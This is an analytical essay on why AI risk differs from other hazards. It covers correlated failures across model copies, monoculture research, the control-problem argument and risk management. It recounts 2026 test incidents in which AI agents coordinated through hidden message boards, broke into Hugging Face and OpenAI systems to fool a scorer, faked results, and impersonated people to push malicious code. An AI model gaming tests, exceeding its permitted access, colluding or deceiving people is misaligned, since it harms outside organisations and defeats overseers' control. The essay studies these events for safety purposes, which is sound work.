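*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, observes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of driverless cars with a fault in their shared decision-making AI. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a country has many bad drivers. A fairer one would compare equal numbers of human-driven and driverless vehicles, each equally likely to be dangerous.

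Suppose a country has a million drivers, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The country should expect about 1,000 dangerous drivers. The actual number typically strays from this average by about 32 (the standard deviation), so it will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose the country replaces the drivers with a million self-driving cars that all run the same AI model, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault. The expected number of dangerous cars is still 1,000, but either all million cars will be dangerous or none will.

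Many real cases fall somewhere in between. Let N be the number of cars, p the chance that each is dangerous, and r the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always dangerous together. The variance of the number of dangerous cars (the square of the standard deviation) is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each car adds p(1 − p) to the variance on its own, plus r times that amount for each of the N − 1 other cars that may share its fault. With a million cars, even a tiny correlation r makes shared faults account for most of the variance.

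| Correlation r | Expected number of dangerous cars | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 318 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 31,607 |

If every dangerous car did the same amount of harm regardless of how many others there were, the expected harm would be equal in all four rows. A cautious planner would still treat the cases differently. Suppose the country's hospitals and police can cope with 5,000 dangerous cars. With independent drivers, the number will practically never get that high, because 5,000 is more than 100 standard deviations above the average. With the shared model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 200 times as many dangerous cars as the country can handle. People would then die of injuries that a hospital with free beds could have treated, so the harm per car would rise and the expected harm would no longer be equal across the rows.

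The two probabilities also rest on different evidence. The country can count its dangerous drivers to check that they make up about 1 in 1,000. But the cars all share one model, which either has the fault or doesn't, so counting cars can't confirm the estimated probability of a fault.

The shared model also has an advantage. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it puts no dangerous cars on the road, whereas the human drivers almost certainly include hundreds of dangerous ones. A planner who wanted the best chance of avoiding any deaths would choose the shared model. The example favours independent drivers only if the planner cares most about avoiding harm too large for the country to absorb.

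A shared fault rarely makes every car crash at once, because each car also has to encounter the situation that triggers it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 driverless taxis because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The fault could appear only when a car encountered a school bus, so people had time to notice it. A sudden failure of the whole fleet would also need a shared trigger, such as a bad update or an attacker who sends the same malicious signal to every car.

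### Whether different models fail together

Using models from several companies would protect against a shared fault if the models failed independently. Researchers call reliance on a single model or rule *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting only one crop. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures coincide.

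Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

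Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting. Two students who have never met may both write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was, most of the apparent correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative. Their criticism is more persuasive because two of them had helped to raise the concern, Raghavan with Kleinberg and Garg with Kim.

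However, Jo and colleagues also found that this correction can hide the similarity it is supposed to measure. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it simply look difficult. OpenAI's models seemed almost independent when analysed alone, but similar once the sample included other companies' models. In a larger and more varied sample, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to their strengths. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

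It may not matter to a planner why the failures coincide, because if every model fails on the same difficult question, all their users get wrong answers. Correcting for question difficulty matters more when comparing AI with people, because people struggle with difficult questions too. There is less evidence on that comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

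A related claim, that language models have merged into an "artificial hivemind", seems premature. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Repeating a metaphor is harmless, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The study that made the hivemind claim also included no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't rule one out.

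Several studies suggest that mixing models helps guard against shared errors, though not as much as the number of models implies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, adjusting for wrong answers that attract most models. It measured similarity partly by how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' writing together. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the most possible, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the agreement above chance but didn't eliminate it.

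Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small open model bet against one another on the answers to questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Dividing the number of copies by the square bracket in the variance formula gives the number of independent forecasters that they are worth:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r] = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

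The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.43, independent forecasters. Ten copies together got 67.6% of the questions right, slightly fewer than one copy alone. Errors by different kinds of model had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten such models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that 30 answers from different models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

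Other results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a cluster of frontier models whose deviations correlated at 0.90, but Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 with each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by language models tend to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways, the opposite of the trend Kim and colleagues found. An organisation may therefore be able to find models with different faults, but it has to measure how they fail on its own tasks.

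Even then, a low correlation between pairs of models doesn't show how often all of them will fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two fail independently of each other. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never, and comparing them two at a time wouldn't reveal which. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly by giving 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably. If it holds up, a backup supplier offers less protection against all models failing at once than pairwise comparisons suggest.

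### Aircraft, software and what remains special

Shared faults are much older than AI. Every Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, despite the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the type, for 20 months in the United States. They could stop the rest of the fleet from flying because the sensors failed on one aircraft at a time.

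The world had less warning on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The failure was much closer to the example of the million identical cars, because the update delivered the fault and its trigger together.

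Copying and speed distinguish AI from people and animals, but not from ordinary software. A critic can fairly argue that society already manages these hazards in software with backups, gradual releases and lawsuits, and could manage AI the same way.

A shared fault is, however, harder to find in AI than in ordinary software. CrowdStrike's engineers traced the outage to a mismatch between the 21 inputs expected and the 20 their program supplied. A fault in a trained model, such as a learned ability to recognise tests, may not be traceable to one specific place. It is also less obvious than a computer crash, because the model may keep giving fluent and mostly correct answers.

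Switching suppliers may also help less with AI than with other technologies, if the studies of shared errors are right, but the difference is one of degree. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People who learn from similar textbooks make similar mistakes. AI developers train their models on much of the same text, and a few models then do the work of very many people.

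### One repair for every copy

Copying can also spread improvements. Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one update, while a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. Evidence also accumulates faster, because each driverless car's record is evidence about every car that runs the same software, whereas we can infer little about one taxi driver from another's spotless record. This is how Waymo could build up its long record in a few years.

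Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar case for shared algorithms in hiring. If every employer uses the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove, because the results depend on a single ranking. They also reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, almost every applicant would have received an interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about a fifth received none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting a job matters, rather than getting many interviews. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, and an applicant the first firm ranks second may be the next firm's top choice.

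Their point about detection applies to safety, unlike their point about jobs. When one firm hires a candidate, it leaves one fewer for the others, whereas one car's crash doesn't stop the next car from crashing. Shared faults can therefore increase the number of accidents, even though they wouldn't increase the number of unemployed people.

A repair also has to work and reach every copy. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses after the company said it had updated the software. CrowdStrike's correction came too late for computers that could no longer start up to download it, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. Some AI developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and they cannot repair those copies.

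Updates can introduce faults as well as remove them, as happened when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. A developer can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small group of users first, as CrowdStrike began doing after its outage. Gradual releases work well for faults that appear within hours, but much less well for faults that stay hidden until most users have the update.

### Whether many copies amount to one actor

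So far the copies have only made the same mistakes, but some writers on AI risk also expect them to act together deliberately. The reader of Carlsmith's essay who compared AIs with clever people thinks this assumption distorts many accounts of an AI takeover. In a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, the name "Alex" refers sometimes to one copy of a model and sometimes to all of them. The reader argues even copies of the same model may not see themselves as one group. As in a human conspiracy, each new recruit to a plot might then disagree and expose it. An AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving people would also have no particular reason to take their side.

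Another reader replies that this argument assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned with human intentions. If they aren't, humans could lose power with much the same result, even if the AIs never form a coalition.

Copies of an AI model might make better conspirators than people because their choices are correlated. Suppose a plot needs 100 recruits, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they are exact copies that all make the same choice, the chance stays at 1%. Copies might not even need to discuss the plan, since the same model tends to respond in the same way to the same situation.

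Copies of an AI system are seldom in the same situation. They receive different instructions and information, and a copy that has to monitor the others has a different job from theirs. Having the same preferences also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Identical twins with the same tastes have conflicting interests when both want the last slice of cake, and copies that each aimed to finish their own task could compete for computing power.

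Some evidence suggests that shared training makes models more alike. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after *preference training*, which developers use to make models better behaved by adjusting them towards the answers that people or other models prefer. In one model family, the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. However, the questions were about common misconceptions, and sharing a false belief is very different from sharing a goal. There is also some evidence of cooperation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though about 500 did not.

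A company that uses AI to check AI has reason to worry even if the AIs never form a coalition. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A checker can miss a dangerous mistake in the same way if it shares a blind spot with the model it checks.

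## Autonomy and the pursuit of goals

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so if someone blocks one way of reaching its goal, it may try another. A fault shared by a million copies of a model, by contrast, does not change in response to people looking for it. Whether this ability to adapt sets AI apart depends on how other hazards respond to precautions.

### How hazards respond to precautions

An asteroid is a *passive* hazard. It follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is watching, so a plan to deflect it only has to account for physics. Worn brake pads and icy doorsteps are also passive hazards.

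Pathogens adapt without intent. When doctors use an antibiotic, the bacteria that happen to resist it survive and multiply, and the drug gradually stops working. The bacteria don't plan this, and they can't learn that a laboratory has announced a new drug and prepare for it.

A burglar is *goal-directed*, meaning that he chooses actions for what he expects them to achieve. He can therefore read about a new alarm and work out a way round it before he meets one. AI agents are goal-directed in the limited sense that they try different routes to an outcome until one works. This describes their behaviour and doesn't imply that they have desires or feelings. Many animals are goal-directed too, but they plan much less than a burglar does. A fox will test a henhouse fence for gaps, but it won't find out in advance when the farmer will be away.

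Many safety calculations assume that failures are random. Suppose a house has an outer and an inner door, and each gust of wind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blowing open each door, independently of the other. Both will blow open in the same gust about once in a million gusts. A burglar with the same chance on each try needs only about 2,000 tries on average, because once he gets through the outer door he can stay inside and work on the inner one. He may also climb through a window that the calculation left out. For the same reason, a door that has withstood years of wind may not keep out a burglar.

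One advantage of goal-directed hazards is that people can sometimes instruct, bargain with or deter them, which is impossible with an earthquake. An AI agent will often stop when its user tells it to, but the worry is that more capable agents might not.

### The control problem as an argument

The *control problem* is how to keep control of an AI system that may be more capable than the people in charge of it. In short form, the argument that people could fail runs:

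1. Capable AI agents pursue goals.
2. Training may give an agent goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.
4. A capable agent may therefore resist correction.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) found that writers on the subject rarely, if ever, set out their reasoning this explicitly. They wrote a longer version of the argument and collected the objections to it.

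Step 1 now has the best evidence. METR's longer software tasks require an agent to plan, notice failures and try again. The best models complete many tasks that take skilled people hours. Critics can still deny that an agent has any goal beyond its current task. For example, an agent that books train tickets and then repairs a spreadsheet may have no goal of its own that connects the two tasks.

There is also good evidence for step 2, but on a small scale. Developers reward results they can measure, which are seldom exactly the results they want. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Vold and Harris compare the problem to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food. They caution that it isn't obvious whether such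 shortcuts show how more advanced systems will behave.

Pinker and several other critics think a superintelligent machine would be too clever to pursue such a narrow goal regardless of the consequences. The usual reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent. For example, a skilled fraudster understands exactly what his victims want and doesn't care. This reply shows only that a clever system with bad goals is possible. Whether one is likely depends on training, since developers don't choose goals at random.

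Step 3, known as *instrumental convergence*, is the most contested. It holds that systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means. For example, an agent asked to book a holiday can't do so if it is switched off, and it may book a better one with a larger budget. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI built to make paperclips takes over resources that people need to survive, because it can turn them into more paperclips. But something can help with a goal and still not be worth pursuing. More money would help most people with most of their plans, yet few of them rob banks to get it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who described these tendencies in 2008, expected them "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that developers could train them away.

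Vold and Harris add two premises to get from resistance to extinction. The first is that somebody could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and the second is that people might then be unable to control it, much as gorillas can't control what humans do to their forests. The advantage might come from an *intelligence explosion*, in which each AI designs a more intelligent successor. Bengio has speculated that growing complexity limits every kind of intelligence, and the philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that a system might lack the resources or inclination to improve itself. Vold and Harris conclude that an explosion is possible but not inevitable. They add that people might lose control without one, for example by putting a narrower system in charge of military decisions.

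They think the whole argument supports a very low probability of extinction, and only through damage to what people need to live. One of their examples, from Russell, is an AI that restores the acidity of the oceans with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

They nevertheless give this argument most of their attention, because they consider the risk new to AI. They also discuss an international race to develop AI and the use of AI in weapons, which they think equally important but similar to risks from earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. They are right that the control problem is unusual for a technology, since a nuclear reactor does not look for ways around its control rods. But people and governments have always pursued goals and resisted correction, so a critic can say that society has long experience with this kind of hazard, although it lacks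 experience with manufactured products that pose it.

In 2021, Vold and Harris complained that there were few compelling examples. As of 2026, there are examples for the first three steps but not for the two extra premises.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Many had an impossible task because their assigned flaw did not lead to the data.

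Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

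The roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the attack are weak evidence of restraint. Of 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, so at most about 50 of the agents that stayed out came from this group. Many of the others may have stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to join it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Meanwhile, other agents were working their way into OpenAI's own network. They had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on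 Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included the check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Unlike any bacterium, they were able to plan around a precaution that they only believed existed.

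In their written reasoning, agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and tended to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part.

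Two other findings on step 3 point in different directions. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But Wijk and colleagues found agents that deliberately crashed or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit a drive to stay switched on. Stopping a single agent might not have ended the project, because the one that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget.

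These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

### Other cases from testing

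The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
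| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The 19 actions do not show that Mythos 5 takes such actions in about a fifth of all runs, because most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

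Anthropic had made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a testing organisation other than AISI had also found OpenAI and Anthropic models trying to compromise outside systems.

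### The deflationary reading

All these cases come from tests of hacking ability, and a critic can explain them without supposing that anyone is losing control of AI. The companies told the models to hack, turned off safeguards that protect the public, and set some tasks that no honest method could solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and didn't specifically tell them not to deceive people. Errors in its instructions also led some agents to treat the exercise as impossible within the rules.

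Safeguards seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI later ran its models with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The company had not been monitoring these tests, but it calculated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

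Ordinary security failures also account for much of the story. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know its significance. The agents first got into Hugging Face with credentials that were exposed on the public internet, where a human intruder could also have found them. These failures support the earlier complaint that calling the agents "rogue" hides a company's responsibility.

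Finally, the agents were pursuing a score, and on this reading the developers got roughly the behavior they had rewarded. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during training and that the training had reinforced them. It traces the message boards to exercises that had taught agents to work together. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking, quoting a Hugging Face employee's remark that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation also found little sign of malice, but it contradicts the claim that the AI didn't know, since agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

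Most of this reading is correct, but it doesn't refute the control problem. Vold and Harris stress that the argument involves no malice and no human-like wish for power. An agent could do harm because access to other people's systems helps it reach an ordinary goal, such as a good test score. Breaking into another company to get that score is a small example of step 3.

Bad security is also only part of the explanation. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI blocked a route that agents had used and rebuilt the affected system, which erased their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, new agents had found other routes and set up new message boards, although they had no memory of the old ones. Wind that blows a door open, by contrast, doesn't look for another way in once the door is fixed. AISI likewise concluded that its faulty instructions were only part of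 the cause, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### What the incidents show about losing control

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the investigators agreed in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought the attack might be the last such warning.

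The incidents are good evidence that some current agents will cross a company's boundaries to reach a blocked goal, cooperate without permission and tamper with records. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain faked results, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority behaved like this. The 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of the total. But a company that runs this many agents has to plan for that minority.

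The evidence for losing control of AI on a large scale is much weaker. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI owned, and the attack faded on 12 July when a large share of them stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest by ordinary means such as cancelling credentials. Some of the agents that lost access just waited. Despite all their messages, the agents found no general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and they often got in one another's way. To take over a society, agents would have to keep running while the owners of their computers tried to stop them, and the agents in July showed nothing near that ability.

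Being able to switch off an AI agent offers limited reassurance, because people have to know when to do it. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, but it did not learn that they were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The investigation did not establish whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

### Limiting autonomy by design

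One response is to refuse to build the most autonomous systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* while working at Hugging Face, which agents attacked the following year. Their paper divides systems into five levels by how much the model controls, illustrated here with an email assistant.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
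|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Drafts a reply for the user to send |
| Router | Which set path the program follows | Sorts messages into urgent and not urgent |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Chooses the calendar and fills in a meeting |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Checks dates and answers messages until the inbox is clear |
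| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | Writes and runs a new program to reorganise the mailbox |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as they hand over control. If a simple processor gets a date wrong in a drafted reply, the user may spot it before sending. A multi-step agent may act on the same mistake by booking a room, inviting ten people and cancelling another meeting. More autonomy also has benefits, such as doing more for the user with less guidance, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. They reviewed products, surveys and research but did not count accidents, so their evidence supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy better than it supports any particular limit on autonomy.

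Fully autonomous agents are hard to distinguish from other agents in practice. Mitchell and colleagues define them as able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Programmers already use agents that write and run code, so only the constraints separate these from fully autonomous agents. OpenAI's agents also had constraints, and got round them. A ban on building fully autonomous agents might not have covered the July tests, because OpenAI had not set out to build any.

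Critics of special concern about AI can reply that autonomy is a design choice. A developer can cut off an agent's internet access, cap its budget or require a person to approve its actions, whereas nobody can change an asteroid's mass. The July evidence partly supports this view. The agents that drove the incident had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, which a developer can limit, and the public version's safeguards greatly reduced the behaviour. If developers can reliably limit autonomy, it justifies building AI carefully but gives little reason to think the technology is uncontrollable.

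These limits also make agents less useful. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take more than eight hours, so delegating the work saves little or no time. Developers can ask people to approve only the risky actions, but then a person or program has to identify them. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July, though an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the agent it reviews. Developers could also restrict the range of tasks an agent can do, but that range is much of what customers pay for. Competition further discourages limits. Vold and Harris describe how a team that pauses to install safety controls could lose its lead to a rival that doesn't.

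The limits also have to hold against an agent that may try to disable them, whereas a lorry doesn't try to disable its speed limiter. AISI now says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, and it is adding narrower internet controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the main message board, an average of about 200 every half hour.

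## Generality and harms that cannot be listed in advance

AI agents are worth paying for because they can do a wide range of tasks, but that range also makes it hard to predict what harm they could do. Safety engineers usually begin with a description of what a product is for, but a general-purpose model has no such description because its users decide how to use it.

### From an intended use to a list of tests

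Risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, has five stages:

1. *Planning*: the organisation states what the product is for, who will use it, where the product ends and how much risk is acceptable.
2. *Identification*: it lists what could go wrong, including misuse that it can reasonably foresee.
3. *Analysis*: it works out how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. *Evaluation*: it compares the results with the limit it set in the first stage.
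5. *Mitigation*: it reduces any risk that is above the limit.

Each stage depends on the one before, so a vague answer in the first stage weakens all the later ones. Makers of medical devices have an international standard for this process, ISO 14971. The planning questions are easy to answer for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate, but hard to answer for a general-purpose model.

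| Question | Infusion pump | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Delivering a fluid at a set rate | Whatever the user asks |
| Who uses it? | Nurses and trained patients | Anyone with an account |
| What could go wrong? | Overdose, blocked tube, air in the line, flat battery | Bad medical advice, a convincing fraud, a working computer virus, and uses nobody has thought of |
| How can engineers test it? | Enter ten times the normal dose and see whether the pump refuses | Try a sample of requests and hope that it is representative |
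| Where does it end? | At the needle and the plug | Wherever its tools and connections end |

Even for an infusion pump, a list of possible hazards is never complete. Between 2005 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, including injuries and deaths. Software errors and confusing controls caused many of the problems. But engineers could add each new problem to the list and check the next pump for it, because the next pump would serve the same purpose.

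### Where the list breaks down

Developers publish documents that state a model's intended uses and limits. Ziosi and colleagues find that this practice is uneven, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Longer lists would help, but no list could include every misuse. A user can also split a harmful project into questions that are each harmless on their own, so even a developer with a complete list of harmful projects wouldn't know which requests to refuse.

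The second difficulty is that a model's abilities vary with the amount of computing a user pays for, as well as with its prompts and tools. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows this. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per hacking task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. On harder exercises it allows 100 million tokens, and it expects that a larger budget would improve the results further.

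The third difficulty is deciding where the system ends. One company might train a model, a second adapt it for bookkeeping, and a third connect it to a firm's bank account. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list what such a system depends on or who is responsible for each connection. So each company can test its own part properly without anyone testing whether the combined system pays forged invoices.

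A general-purpose model can also do harm by working well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes between harm caused by competence, where a model succeeds at something people don't want, and harm caused by incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Pump engineers mostly look for failures, but a search for failures would miss a model that writes flawless code for a hacker. Chin therefore treats a model's dangerous abilities as the hazard, even though many of them are also useful.

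These difficulties are much smaller for a narrow use of the same model. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes can list the likely mistakes, such as leaving out an allergy, and count how often each one happens. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this *downstream* safety, because it assesses a system in the setting where people use it. *Upstream* safety concerns what a frontier model might do across all its uses, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The hospital can use established methods for downstream safety, but the developer sells the same model to the hospital, the bookkeeper and millions of strangers, so it also has to deal with upstream safety.

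### Systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which treats generality as one of three properties that are most dangerous in combination. The other two are autonomy and intelligence, which here means competence at a task. Risk generally increases with each of them, and systems that have all three are the hardest to control. The Consensus gives three examples of systems that don't:

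- A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy, since it cuts the grass without anyone steering it, but it has little generality or intelligence.
- AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in that one field but has little autonomy or generality.
- A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have high autonomy and intelligence. It would still pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it would be able to do only one thing.

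Such a car could still run someone over, but it couldn't raise money, copy itself to another computer or persuade a mechanic not to disconnect it.

Developers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting any one of the properties. They can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a *sandbox*, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for easy work, such as summarising an email. They can limit generality by *unlearning*, training a model to lose its ability in one dangerous field, such as the biology of deadly germs.

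Unlearning works less well once anyone can download a model, because a few hundred steps of hostile retraining can restore the removed ability. Protection seems to last longer when developers leave the dangerous material out of the original training data. In one experiment, models trained without it were more than ten times as resistant to retraining as models that developers had tried to fix after training.

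The inference from three properties to three remedies is sound for loss of control but weaker for misuse. A chatbot that never acts on its own has little autonomy, but a fraudster who follows its advice provides the autonomy it lacks. People can also get all three properties by combining systems that each lack some of them. For example, an agent with little skill in biology might use a tool like AlphaFold when it needs one.

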